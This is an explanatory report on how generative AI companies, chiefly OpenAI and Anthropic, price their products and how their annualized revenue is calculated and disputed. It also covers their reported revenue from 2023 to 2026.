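# Revenue growth of generative AI companies, the business case for enterprise chatbots, and the effect of commercial pressure on safety and release decisions

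## What generative AI companies sell and how they charge for it

Generative artificial intelligence is software that produces text, computer code, images or sound on request. A few companies build the large models behind it, and since late 2022 their sales have grown from almost nothing to tens of billions of dollars a year. Most of that money comes from chatbots, coding tools and direct access to the models. The same companies decide how long to test a new model, which requests it should refuse and when to release it, so how they make money interests people who worry about safety as well as investors.

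This report discusses OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, more than any other generative AI companies. Both are frontier labs, the industry's name for companies that train the most capable general-purpose models.

### Models, chatbots and agents

A large language model is a program that predicts which piece of text is likely to come next in a given passage. These pieces are called tokens, and a token is about three quarters of an English word. Developers start with a network of billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. They run enormous amounts of text through it and adjust the weights after each batch to improve the predictions. Then they train it further on graded examples until it follows instructions instead of just continuing the text it receives. This whole process, called training, can take months on thousands of specialised chips, and the developer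 pays for it before the model earns anything.

Inference is running the finished model, whose weights no longer change. The model takes in the customer's text, produces one token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. Every token takes some computing, so every answer costs the developer a little money. Output generally costs more than input because chips can process a whole request in parallel but must generate the reply one token at a time. At the leading models' current prices, an output token costs five times as much as an input token.

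A chatbot lets users exchange messages with a model. The model doesn't retain earlier messages, so the chatbot's software sends the previous conversation with each new message, and the input grows as the conversation continues.

An agent is a model running in a loop with tools. When a programmer asks for a bug fix, for example, the model's output names an action, such as opening a file or running a test. The software carries out the action, appends the result to the text and calls the model again, repeating this until the job is finished. An answer in a chat window may take one call to the model, while a bug fix can take a hundred. According to Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2*, Fable, the company's strongest generally available model for technical work, can run engineering projects for days and coordinate more than a thousand subordinate agents. That claim comes from Anthropic's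 own testing, but it suggests how many tokens one customer can now use.

### Four ways of charging

Consumer subscriptions are the most familiar product. ChatGPT Plus costs $20 a month, the same as when OpenAI introduced it in February 2023. Lindy (2026), a software vendor that compares the plans, also lists a cheaper tier called Go at $8 and a Pro tier at $100, $200 or $500. For Anthropic's individual plans, Runbear (2026), another vendor, lists Claude Pro at $20 a month, Max at $100 with five times the usage, and Ultra at $200 with ten times Pro's weekly usage. Price rises in proportion to the usage allowance, so these flat fees already charge for usage to some extent. They also don't always cover the strongest model, since Anthropic gives Pro subscribers access to Fable only if they buy extra usage credits.

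Companies can buy seats, which are subscriptions for named employees under one account. OpenAI's *Managing billing and seats in ChatGPT Business* lists the standard seat at $25 per user per month, or $20 on an annual plan, with a minimum of two seats. A premium seat costs $125, or $100 on an annual plan. The employer gets central billing and control over who has access.

Developers who build a model into their own product pay by the token. They connect through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. OpenAI's top model, GPT-6.2 Astra, costs the same, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra und Sol* on the German technology site Hardwareluxx. Both models cost 20% less than the ones they replaced.

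Advertising is the newest of the four. OpenAI began placing advertisements below ChatGPT's answers in February 2026. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, advertisers pay per view or per click, and the company recommends a starting maximum bid of $3 to $5 a click. OpenAI shows no advertisements to subscribers on the Plus, Pro and business plans or to accounts it identifies as belonging to minors.

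Actual prices appear to run lower than maximum bids. The rate for a thousand views fell from $60 at launch to as little as $25 nine weeks later, according to Digiday's *‘Everything is coming down’*. Search Engine Journal's *Google Search Ad Visits Out-Earned ChatGPT Ads In U.S*, which covers a working paper by Maximilian Kaiser and Christian Schulze, reports that the largest publicly known account paid $1.72 a click. Kaiser and Schulze tracked sales on 102 advertisers' sites and found that a visit from a ChatGPT ad brought in $0.89 in the United States, against $2.45 for a visit from a paid search ad. They estimate that a ChatGPT click would have to cost about 26 cents to match the return on search ads. That estimate is uncertain because one advertiser supplied 76% of the ChatGPT revenue in their American data, and resampling the advertisers gave values from 5 to 57 cents.

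### What one conversation costs

Suppose a shop uses a model to answer its customers, and a typical conversation takes 5,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. The input, about 3,750 words, would hold the shop's instructions to the model, a few passages from its returns policy and the customer's messages. The output would be about 750 words of replies. OpenAI's rate card for large customers gives the pricing formula, which multiplies the tokens of each kind by their rate and adds the results. On Fable or Astra, the input costs 5,000 ÷ 1,000,000 × $8, or 4 cents, and the output costs 1,000 ÷ 1,000,000 × $40, also 4 cents, for a total of 8 cents.

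OpenAI sells smaller models for far less, including GPT-6.2 Sol, its model for everyday work, and GPT-6 Luna, which is cheaper still.

| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | One conversation | A million conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 | $40 | 8 cents | $80,000 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 | $10 | 2 cents | $20,000 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 | 0.1 cents | $1,000 |

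The most expensive option costs eighty times as much as the cheapest. The shop would have to test whether Luna would handle an angry customer with a lost parcel well enough.

Several things can raise or lower the bill. Current models often write out their reasoning before they reply, and that text counts as output. If Astra produced 3,000 tokens of reasoning in the shop's conversation, the cost would rise from 8 cents to 20. OpenAI notes that a higher reasoning setting doesn't change the price per token but can change how many tokens a request uses, so two models with identical price lists can cost quite different amounts to use. A web search adds a cent, plus the cost of the tokens it returns. Anthropic charges double for a faster mode of Fable. OpenAI takes 40% off Astra's rates for eligible background requests if the customer can wait up to eight hours, which would suit a nightly batch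 of reports but not live support.

The largest discount applies to text that the model has recently processed, known as cached input. Fable charges 20 cents per million tokens for it instead of $8. This makes little difference for a short support conversation but a large one for agents. A coding agent might take 100 steps, each time sending the model an average of 50,000 tokens of files and history and writing 500 tokens. The output would cost $2. The five million input tokens would cost $40 at the full rate and $1 at the cached rate. A real bill would fall somewhere in between, since the new text at each step is charged at the full rate (and sellers may charge extra for storing it).

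### Fixed seats and rising token bills

Sellers can charge a fixed price per seat because they cap how much each seat can use. A standard ChatGPT Business seat costs $20 a month on an annual plan, which at Astra's list price would buy 250 of the shop's conversations, or about twelve per working day. Many office workers use less than that. Someone who leaves an agent running all afternoon uses much more, and without a cap the seller would have to cover the extra cost. OpenAI's premium seat costs five times as much as the standard one and has five times the usage limit, and a company that wants more can buy credits.

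Per-seat pricing gives the buyer a predictable bill. On OpenAI's annual plan, fifty standard seats cost $1,000 a month however much the staff use them. OpenAI charges for every seat in the workspace, including unassigned ones, and lack of use alone does not qualify a seat for a refund.

With token pricing, the buyer carries the risk instead, because each request adds to the bill and there is no natural ceiling. Large customers increasingly buy on these terms even when their staff only use the ordinary chatbot. According to Runbear, Anthropic's Enterprise plan charges $20 per seat per month for access alone and bills every token separately at standard API rates. Anthropic is moving customers on older plans to this arrangement as their contracts come up for renewal. OpenAI now also has token-based agreements with some Enterprise customers. If 100 employees on a plan like Anthropic's each ran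 one task a day like the coding job above, the seats would cost $2,000 a month. The tokens would cost at least $6,300 over 21 working days, even if nearly all the input were billed at the cached rate.

Falling prices do not necessarily shrink these bills. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that OpenAI cut the price of one small model by roughly 80% in July 2026. But customers are also deploying more agents to complete more steps and using more tokens per task, as Rolfes points out in an interview in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*. Rolfes expects payment by use to replace subscriptions altogether. That seems too strong for consumers, many of whom would probably rather pay a flat $20 than track their usage. Some organisations have also pulled back already because of consumption costs, according to Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of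 Enterprise AI*.

### Who sells

OpenAI and Anthropic sell directly to consumers, businesses and developers, and AI is nearly their whole business. The other large model builders have other sources of income. Google makes the Gemini models and earns most of its money from advertising. Its parent company, Alphabet, took in $63.35 billion from search and related products in the third quarter of 2026, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Ads Vs. Google Search Ads*. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, has a model called Muse Spark. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, has an AI division that makes Grok. These companies can afford to give a model away, or include it in an existing product, for longer than a company that depends on income from its models.

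Cloud companies rent out computing capacity and resell other firms' models. Microsoft, Amazon and Google all offer Claude. Microsoft and Amazon also offer OpenAI's models, and Google agreed in October 2026 to sell them too, according to CoinGape's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Major AI Performance Upgrades*. Buyers have little reason to choose one seller over another on price. ModelIndex.ai's *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026) shows Amazon and Microsoft charging the same $8 and $40 as OpenAI, with 10% more for processing in American data centres. Customers who buy through a cloud company gain convenience, such as one invoice from a supplier they already use.

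*Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also compete with it for users. Amazon and Google are also among Anthropic's biggest shareholders and rent it the computers it runs on.

The last group, developers of open-weight models, gives the weights away, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a model without paying the developer for each token. Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, make many of the best-known open-weight models. Users still have to pay for computing, on chips they own or rent, and some of these developers also sell access to versions they run themselves. Axios reports that cheaper Chinese open-weight models have put pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic to show that their models are worth the higher price.

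### From ChatGPT to coding agents

OpenAI released ChatGPT as a free research preview in November 2022 and added a paid version within three months. For the next two years or so, the typical paying customer was an individual using the chatbot, and companies typically bought the same product with better administrative tools. Developers could already pay for model access by the token, and many used it to build their own chatbots. Anthropic's consumer product was much less famous, and the company concentrated early on training its models to write code.

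Code suits an agent because a computer can run it. When a test fails, the model gets the error message and tries again, so no person has to judge each attempt. Programmers' time is expensive, and a single coding job uses far more tokens than a chat. Anthropic released Claude Code, an agent that works on a programmer's files, as a preview in February 2025, and OpenAI released its own agent, Codex, that spring. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) credited business adoption and Claude Code with most of the fivefold growth in Anthropic's pace of sales between the end of 2025 and late May 2026. Most of the company's revenue now comes from businesses that pay by the token, according to Daily Sabah's report on the prospectus Anthropic filed in October 2026 before its initial public offering. OpenAI has since focused more on developers and business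 customers, and every standard or premium seat in ChatGPT Business now includes Codex.

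## How annualized revenue is calculated and why published figures disagree

Recognized revenue is the amount a company may book for a past period under accounting rules, roughly the value of what it delivered in that period. When a customer pays $240 up front for a year of one ChatGPT Business seat, OpenAI books $20 each month. Companies book token sales as customers use the tokens.

Annualized revenue, or run rate, is in its simplest form the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12. A company that took in $1 billion in June has an annualized revenue of $12 billion, even if it took in only $5 billion in all of the previous year. No accounting rule defines the measure, so each company chooses its own formula.

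Anthropic set out its formula in its prospectus. OnlyCFO (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1*, reproduces the definition, which comes to this:

Run-rate revenue = (usage fees over the last 28 days × 13) + (monthly subscription fees × 12)

A 28-day period always includes four weekends, when offices presumably use less, and thirteen such periods make 364 days. If usage fees came to $5 billion in the last 28 days and subscribers paid $1 billion a month, the run rate would be $65 billion (13 × $5 billion) plus $12 billion (12 × $1 billion), or $77 billion.

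OpenAI has not made its prospectus public, so outsiders know its formula for annualized revenue only from the press. The company adds revenue from active subscriptions to a yearly projection of recent usage, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a reprinted Wall Street Journal report. Companies also choose which income to count. OpenAI's June 2025 figure of $10 billion in annual recurring revenue excluded licensing income from Microsoft and one-off deals, according to Finance News Network's *OpenAI hits US$10bn in annual recurring revenue* (2025).

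### Two true figures for one quarter

OpenAI's revenue rose by roughly 50% to $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to investor documents described in Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*. Multiplying that quarter's revenue by four gives $40 billion, but OpenAI also told investors that it ended September with roughly $50 billion in annualized revenue, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI regains momentum with record $10b quarter*.

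Growth accounts for nearly all of the difference. If revenue grows steadily and rises 50% from one quarter to the next, it rises about 14.5% a month. The $10 billion then splits into $2.9 billion for July, $3.3 billion for August and $3.8 billion for September. September's revenue times 12 is about $45.5 billion, and another half month of growth would bring the annualized pace to nearly $49 billion by the last day of the month. OpenAI's sales also surged after it launched GPT-6 in September, which would have pushed the pace at the end of the month a little higher.

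Recognized revenue and run rate can differ much more over a whole year. Anthropic recognized about $4.6 billion in 2025. Its run rate at the end of that year was about $9 billion, according to Cyprus Mail's *anthropic revenue run rate tops 65 billion source says* (2026). Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* puts OpenAI's audited 2025 revenue at $13.07 billion, but treats the number as reported because it came from a leak. OpenAI's annualized revenue at the start of 2026 was $20 billion. The $4.6 billion is what Anthropic earned in 2025, while the $9 billion was a better basis for estimating its 2026 revenue, though still far too low, since the company recognized $33.2 billion in the first nine months alone.

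Leaked run rates deserve some suspicion because companies share them with investors they hope will buy stock. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue run rate tops $65bn, a source says* made this point about an end-of-July figure from one unnamed person. The figure held up when Anthropic later filed third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion, which is $67.8 billion when multiplied by four. A company with a run rate of $65 billion at the end of July should have been at about that level by the middle of the quarter, if Sacra's *Anthropic* (2026) is right in estimating that the run rate reached $80 billion by the end of October.

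### When growth stops

OpenAI's annualized revenue at the end of November was still $50 billion, nearly 20% below the company's internal outlook for the quarter. If the pace holds through December, OpenAI will recognize about $12.5 billion in the fourth quarter, 25% more than in the third. The quarterly accounts would then show healthy growth well after it had stopped, so the run rate is more useful for seeing when growth stopped.

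Annualized revenue is misleading when read as a year's income. In early October, OpenAI told investors it expected the figure to reach at least $70 billion by the end of the year, according to Infobae's *OpenAI esperaba llegar a 70.000 millones de dólares* (2026), citing Bloomberg. That required 40% growth in three months, and there was none in the first two. Investors who had valued the company on its growth were left with its current level of revenue.

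A fall in usage would do more damage, because customers who pay by the token can stop at any time. Usage fees made up 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. According to Sacra, the company had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue still to recognize at the end of September, a small part of what its run rate would bring in over a year.

A good spell inflates annualized revenue more when the figure is based on a shorter period. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, said in December that ChatGPT's advertising had reached a $3 billion run rate on Cyber Monday, one of the busiest days of the year for online shopping. At that rate, OpenAI took in about $8 million from advertisers that day. Gupta reported in *OpenAI’s annualised revenue stalls at $50 billion despite GPT-6.2 launch* that Friar warned against overselling a one-day figure. Within days, Infobae gave $3 billion as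 the advertising business's current annualized revenue without mentioning that the figure was based on a single day.

### Gross and net reporting

When a company buys Claude through Amazon's cloud service, Amazon collects the money, keeps a fee and passes on the rest. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) worked out the typical fee from a leaked copy of Anthropic's filing. In 2025 about $2.16 billion of Anthropic's sales went through the cloud marketplaces, and Anthropic paid them roughly $351 million, or about 16 cents per dollar.

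Anthropic receives $84 of the customer's $100 payment. Under gross reporting, the lab books the full $100 as revenue and the $16 fee as an expense. Under net reporting, it books only the $84 as revenue. The table uses an assumed computing cost of $50 for answering the customer's requests.

| | Gross | Net |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $100 | $84 |
| Cloud company's fee, booked as an expense | $16 | none |
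| Computing | $50 | $50 |
| Left over | $34 | $34 |
| Left over, as a share of revenue | 34% | about 40% |

The lab has the same money in the bank either way. Gross reporting makes it look bigger and somewhat less profitable.

US accounting rules require a company to report revenue gross or net depending on who controls the service before the customer receives it. A seller that controls it is the "principal" and reports gross, while one that only arranges for another company to provide it is the "agent" and reports net. To decide who has control, accountants look at who must deliver the product and fix it if it fails, and who sets the price. This takes judgment when one company built the model and another runs it in its own data centres and bills the customer.

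Anthropic considers itself the principal and treats the cloud companies as distribution channels, so it books the full $100 when a customer makes a $100 purchase through one of them. OpenAI records only its share of certain partner sales (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*). On sales through Microsoft, it deducts Microsoft's cut and books the rest (Clubic, 2026, *OpenAI accuse Anthropic de gonfler ses revenus de 8 milliards de dollars*). The same $100 purchase can therefore add $100 to one lab's revenue and less to the other's, and both methods comply with accounting rules.

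In April 2026 Denise Dresser, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, told staff in a memo that this practice inflated Anthropic's $30 billion run rate by about $8 billion, as Mint's *OpenAI leaked memo slams Anthropic* reported. Clubic pointed out that a run rate of $22 billion would have put Anthropic behind OpenAI, which was at $24 to $25 billion.

Dresser's $8 billion looks too high if the aim is just to take out the fees. In 2025 the fees came to less than 8% of Anthropic's revenue, which on $30 billion would be $2.3 billion. They have probably grown since. A commenter on OnlyCFO's article, working from the prospectus, put the increase in the first half of 2026 at $2.7 billion, about 17% of that half's revenue. The same share of $30 billion would be $5 billion.

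By the third quarter, this dispute no longer affected the ranking. Anthropic's $16.96 billion would be $12.4 billion if reduced by Dresser's proportion of about 27%, which is still more than OpenAI's $10 billion.

### How $70 billion became $50 billion

In late September 2026 several news organisations reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was approaching $70 billion. On October 8 the Financial Times, citing documents OpenAI had given investors, reported that the figure for the end of September was close to $50 billion. Funds that hold chip makers' shares fell by 2% to 3% that day. OpenAI had not lost any sales, and the press has reported two explanations for the $20 billion difference.

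One explanation is that the $70 billion figure was grossed up to count partner sales in full. Mills's sources said this was meant to give investors a like-for-like comparison with Anthropic, and a person familiar with the matter gave Reuters a similar account (*OpenAI's Sep annualised revenue nears $50 billion, below earlier estimate*, 2026).

Published figures can also disagree because someone misapplies a growth rate. According to Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026), investors had estimated OpenAI's annualized revenue at $40 billion in August. When OpenAI later told them that revenue had grown by 70%, they added 70% to the $40 billion.

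The growth-rate error probably explains most of the gap. Adding 70% to $40 billion gives $68 billion, exactly the figure CNBC published in September, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* (2026). For grossing up alone to explain the gap, OpenAI's cloud partners would need sales of $20 billion a year if OpenAI counted none of those sales, as Reuters reported. If it left out only a fee of 16 cents per dollar, like the one Anthropic pays, they would need sales of $125 billion, which is out of the question.

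The 70% growth probably covered the whole summer, because $50 billion is 70% more than $29 billion, which is close to OpenAI's pace in the second quarter ($6.7 billion, or $27 billion over four quarters). If so, investors who added the 70% to an August estimate counted part of the summer's growth twice. Annualized revenue of $70 billion on OpenAI's own books would have meant about $5.8 billion in September alone, leaving $4.2 billion for July and August together, which is less than OpenAI's revenue for two average months in the spring.

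The two explanations can both be right, though. Asianet Newsable's summary of the Financial Times report, *MSFT, ORCL, NVDA, QQQ In Focus*, says that the $40 billion estimate for August came from attempts to gross up OpenAI's figures. The wish to compare the labs would then explain why anyone made a separate estimate, and the misplaced growth rate would explain most of its size. The accounts differ on who made the calculation. Reuters wrote that OpenAI had indicated the higher figure to investors, while the Financial Times attributed the discrepancy to the investors' own calculations, according to Singh in *OpenAI's annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously signaled, FT reports*. OpenAI declined to comment to the Financial Times.

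### Net revenue retention

Investors also use net revenue retention to see whether existing customers spend more over time. It takes the customers a company had a year ago and divides what they spend now by what they spent then. Anthropic compares the latest three months with the same three months a year earlier, and at the end of September 2026 the result was about 900%. This means that a group of customers that spent $100 a year earlier now spends about $900, even after allowing for those who cut back or left (The Indian Express, *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*, 2026). For comparison, the data company Snowflake reported about 150% when it went public (Protos, *Anthropic outranks most IPOs in history*, 2026).

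The retention rate adds up all customers' spending before dividing, so a few customers can account for the entire increase. If ten customers each spent $100 last year, and this year nine spend $100 again while the tenth spends $8,100, total spending rises from $1,000 to $9,000. That is a retention rate of 900%, even though the typical customer's spending hasn't changed. Anthropic has not published the median across customers, which OnlyCFO would prefer to see.

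Customers who started small push the ratio up the most. Anthropic counts anyone who spent at least $1 in the earlier period, so a bank that tried Claude for $500 in the summer of 2025 and rolled it out for $500,000 a year later counts as a thousandfold increase. There must be many such cases, because more than 11,900 customers brought in at least $100,000 each in the year to September 2026, against more than 950 the year before, so most of the large accounts were small or absent a year earlier. They can't repeat that jump from their present size, so the ratio will very probably fall in 2027 even if they all keep spending more.

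The definition also leaves out subscribers to Claude's Pro and Max plans. Anthropic says it excludes them because fixed-price plans don't expand and contract in the way the measure is meant to capture. Protos objects that outsiders may now never learn how many of these subscribers cancel.

The ratio also excludes new customers. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was about $1.4 billion, and nine times that is about $12.5 billion. So the customers in the calculation accounted for at most about three quarters of the $17 billion Anthropic recognized a year later. The rest came from new customers and from Pro and Max.

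### Reading a published revenue figure

- Find the period behind it. Dividing an annualized figure by 12 gives roughly the month's sales, and a figure scaled up from one day needs dividing by 365.
- Compare it with the nearest quarter of recognized revenue times four. For a company growing 50% a quarter, a closing run rate about a fifth higher is normal. A gap of 70% needs explaining.
- Check whether sales through cloud companies count in full, in part or not at all, especially before ranking two labs.
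- Look for the origin of the number: audited accounts, other filed figures, a company statement or an unnamed person. If it came from a fundraising pitch, wait for the filing.
- Make sure it describes something that has happened. In the autumn of 2026, "$70 billion" was both a mistaken estimate of OpenAI's pace in September and its target for December.
- For a retention rate, ask which customers count and how much they were spending at the start.

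## Reported revenue of the leading companies, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023 and $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026. OpenAI's revenue was far higher for most of that period, but Anthropic passed it in the spring of 2026.

The evidence for Anthropic's figures is better than for OpenAI's because they come from a prospectus, which under US rules must include audited accounts for full years, although the latest quarters may be unaudited. Financial Express lists the annual figures from the October filing, and its *Anthropic revised S-1* has the later quarters. OpenAI hasn't published any accounts. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, by the journalist Ed Zitron (2026), gives its annual revenue from leaked audited statements, which the Financial Times verified independently.

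The only 2026 revenue figures outsiders have for OpenAI are those it gave its investors. Revenue was $5.7 billion in the first quarter, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1*, and $6.7 billion in the second, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI第二季度营收67亿美元 增速18%远不及对手Anthropic* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal report. A third figure comes from the investor documents that Jin described.

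| Recognized revenue | Anthropic | Evidence | OpenAI | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | audited | – | – |
| 2024 | $386 million | audited | $3.7 billion | audited, leaked |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | audited | $13.07 billion | audited, leaked |
| First quarter 2026 | $4.73 billion | filed, unaudited | $5.7 billion | press reports of investor documents |
| Second quarter 2026 | $11.56 billion | filed, unaudited | $6.7 billion | press reports of investor briefings |
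| Third quarter 2026 | $16.96 billion | filed, unaudited | about $10 billion | press reports of investor documents |
| First nine months of 2026 | $33.24 billion | filed, unaudited | about $22.4 billion | sum of the three quarters |

Anthropic's revenue began growing much faster around the start of 2026. ABC Color's *Anthropic actualiza su folleto de salida a bolsa* (2026) gives $2.545 billion for the first nine months of 2025, which leaves about $2.05 billion for the fourth quarter. Revenue then more than doubled in each of the next two quarters and grew 47% in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic overtook OpenAI by growing much faster, though OpenAI also grew throughout, by 18% in the second quarter and about 50% in the third.

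Gross reporting of cloud sales doesn't explain the second-quarter change in rank, because Anthropic would still have about $8.5 billion in revenue after Dresser's disputed adjustment.

Judging by run rates, the crossing came a little earlier. Most of the figures below come from unnamed sources or from the companies themselves, and the two companies use different formulas.

| Annualized revenue | Anthropic | OpenAI |
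|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | nearly $1 billion (unnamed sources) | $6 billion (company) |
| End of 2025 | about $9 billion (press reports) | over $20 billion (company) |
| April 2026 | $30 billion (press reports) | $24 to $25 billion (press reports) |
| July and August 2026 | $65 billion, July (unnamed source) | over $40 billion, August (unnamed sources) |
| End of September 2026 | – | about $50 billion (investor documents) |
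| End of October 2026 | about $80 billion (outside estimate) | – |
| End of November 2026 | – | about $50 billion (unnamed sources) |

OpenAI's finance chief gave the company's figures for 2024 and 2025, as reported in Storyboard18's *OpenAI revenue tops $20 billion as computing capacity triples*. The August figure is from a Financial Times story quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. According to that story, OpenAI's run rate had risen 35% since the start of the quarter, which implies about $30 billion at the end of June and fits the 70% growth OpenAI gave for the whole quarter.

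### AI sales inside larger companies

The technology companies that compete with OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish revenue figures comparable to those in these tables. Microsoft told investors in January 2025 that its AI business had passed $13 billion in annualized revenue, about twice OpenAI's pace at the time. But cloud companies also earn money by renting computers to AI developers. Zitron found that OpenAI paid Microsoft $17.2 billion for services in 2025, more than OpenAI's own revenue. Some of that money presumably came from OpenAI's investors, so Microsoft's AI revenue doesn't measure how much customers spent on AI.

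Revenue totals can also count the same dollar several times. If a company buys $100 of Claude usage through Amazon, Anthropic books $100 and Amazon books a fee of about $16. If Anthropic then pays Amazon $50 for the computers that answered the requests, Amazon books that too. The two companies' combined "AI revenue" is about $166, though the customer spent $100.

It is also unclear how much revenue to attribute to AI when a company adds it to an existing product. Google shows AI-written answers above its search results, and outsiders cannot tell how much advertising revenue it would lose without them. Alphabet reports consumer subscriptions to Gemini together with YouTube subscriptions and phones, and includes Gemini's business sales in Google Cloud. Amazon likewise reports its cloud business as a whole. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, SpaceX's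 AI division also supplies computing to Anthropic, so the division's sales can include rent from a direct competitor.

MiniMax and Zhipu, two Chinese developers that listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, are easier to compare because models are nearly all they sell. In their listing documents, MiniMax reported about $30 million of revenue for 2024, and Zhipu reported 312 million yuan, or about $43 million. Their combined revenue was less than a fifth of Anthropic's that year. Both publish the weights of many of their models, so much of the use of those models brings them no revenue.

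### What each company depends on

About $3.8 billion of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from customers who paid by usage and $789 million from subscriptions, according to Reuters. Usage fees fell from 83% of revenue in 2025 to 79% in 2026. The remaining 21% comes to about $7 billion for nine months. If nearly all of that is subscriptions, subscription revenue grew even faster than usage revenue.

Coding explains much of the usage, though it is hard to say how much. Rolfes, the analyst Morningstar interviewed, called Claude Code the biggest catalyst for Anthropic's growth and put the product's run rate above $2.5 billion in February 2026. That was only about an eighth of the company's first-quarter pace, but it excludes the token fees Anthropic earns from the many programming tools other companies run on Claude. These tools were already an important source of demand in mid-2025, according to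 Silicon UK's *Anthropic 'Reaches $3bn' AI Revenue Rate, Spurred By Business*.

In its prospectus, Anthropic also compares the spending of business customers with and without Claude Code. In the third quarter, the highest-spending 5% of those with it spent about twenty times as much per month as a typical business customer without it, according to the Chinese technology site ITHome (2026). This comparison exaggerates the coding tool's effect, because the top 5% of almost any group of customers spend far more than a typical customer.

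In late 2024 OpenAI said that most of its revenue came from ChatGPT subscriptions. By the end of March 2026 businesses accounted for more than 40%, and OpenAI expected them to match consumers by the end of the year, according to Infobae's *OpenAI ya vende más a empresas que a usuarios* (2026). On November 4 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said that businesses already brought in most of the company's revenue. Their earlier share was around 30%, according to Perez's *OpenAI president Greg Brockman says company could be IPO ready in 2027*.

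Brockman credited the third quarter's 70% rise in annualized revenue to a doubling of business revenue, but that can't be the whole explanation. If businesses made up 45% of the total at the end of June, which is a guess between the March and November figures, doubling their spending would have raised the total by 45%. The other 25 points would have come from consumers and advertisers, whose combined spending would have grown by almost half in three months. Businesses would have needed to supply 70% of revenue before the quarter began for the doubling to account for all of the growth.

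ChatGPT had about 100 million paying customers in the third quarter, or 8.5% of its weekly users, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). If those customers brought in just under half of the quarter's $10 billion, each paid about $16 a month on average, which is plausible for a mix of $8 and $20 plans.

Advertising is still a small part of OpenAI's revenue. In August the company said its advertising business was heading for $1 billion a year, according to *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. By early November advertising had reached a $2 billion run rate, about 4% of the company's total. Advertisers' spending depends on how many people use ChatGPT and for how long, so advertising gives OpenAI a reason to care about the nine in ten users who pay nothing.

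### Large customers and cloud partners

Anthropic's five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of its revenue, or $8.3 billion, in the first nine months of 2026. No single customer exceeded 10%, whereas two customers had each brought in 12% in 2025. Anthropic seems to be becoming less dependent on its largest customers. Based on Sacra's figures, the top five supplied 21% of revenue in the third quarter, which implies about 29% in the first half.

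About 11,900 customers who each brought in at least $100,000 accounted for 74% of Anthropic's revenue over the year to September, according to Sacra. The other 26% came from about 40 million smaller customers, who spent an average of about $230 each. Many of the biggest customers have no long-term contract, and Anthropic warned investors that they could cut or stop their spending.

The share of Anthropic's revenue that comes through cloud marketplaces rose from 11% in 2023 to 32% in 2024 and 47% in 2025, then levelled off at 48% in the first half of 2026. These sales create a different kind of dependence. Anthropic sets the prices and contracts directly with thousands of separate customers, but the cloud companies handle the billing. At the end of 2025, the cloud companies were responsible for collecting 60% of the $909 million that customers owed Anthropic, up from 42% a year earlier. They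 can also see Anthropic's commercial terms, and they sell models of their own. If a cloud company decided to promote its own model, Anthropic could lose new sales even if its customers were happy with Claude.

Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies, as Nolan reported. That is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion on nine months' sales. The Barron's article reprinted by Mint suggests that these customers probably include other AI developers training their models on Claude's answers. Stricter enforcement would therefore cost Anthropic substantial revenue, at least in the short run.

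OpenAI has not disclosed comparable information about its largest customers, but the leaked accounts list two shareholders that are also customers. SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, paid OpenAI $867 million in 2025, and Microsoft paid $303 million. Together, these payments made up about 9% of OpenAI's revenue that year.

### How Anthropic overtook OpenAI

Brockman said in Mint's *OpenAI had ‘rough’ first half of year before coding takeoff, Brockman Says* that in the first half of 2026 "we weren't really even in the conversation" in coding, and that OpenAI had Codex "but no one was talking about it." An executive promoting a recovery has some reason to exaggerate the low point, but this is an admission by the company that was behind, and it matches what Anthropic's customers were buying.

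Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) attributes Anthropic's lead to its early focus on business customers. The record supports this. Anthropic's run rate tripled from about $1 billion to $3 billion in the first five months of 2025, mostly from sales to companies, while ChatGPT still brought in most of OpenAI's revenue. Brockman told the same audience that potential business customers had asked a year earlier whether OpenAI was committed to them.

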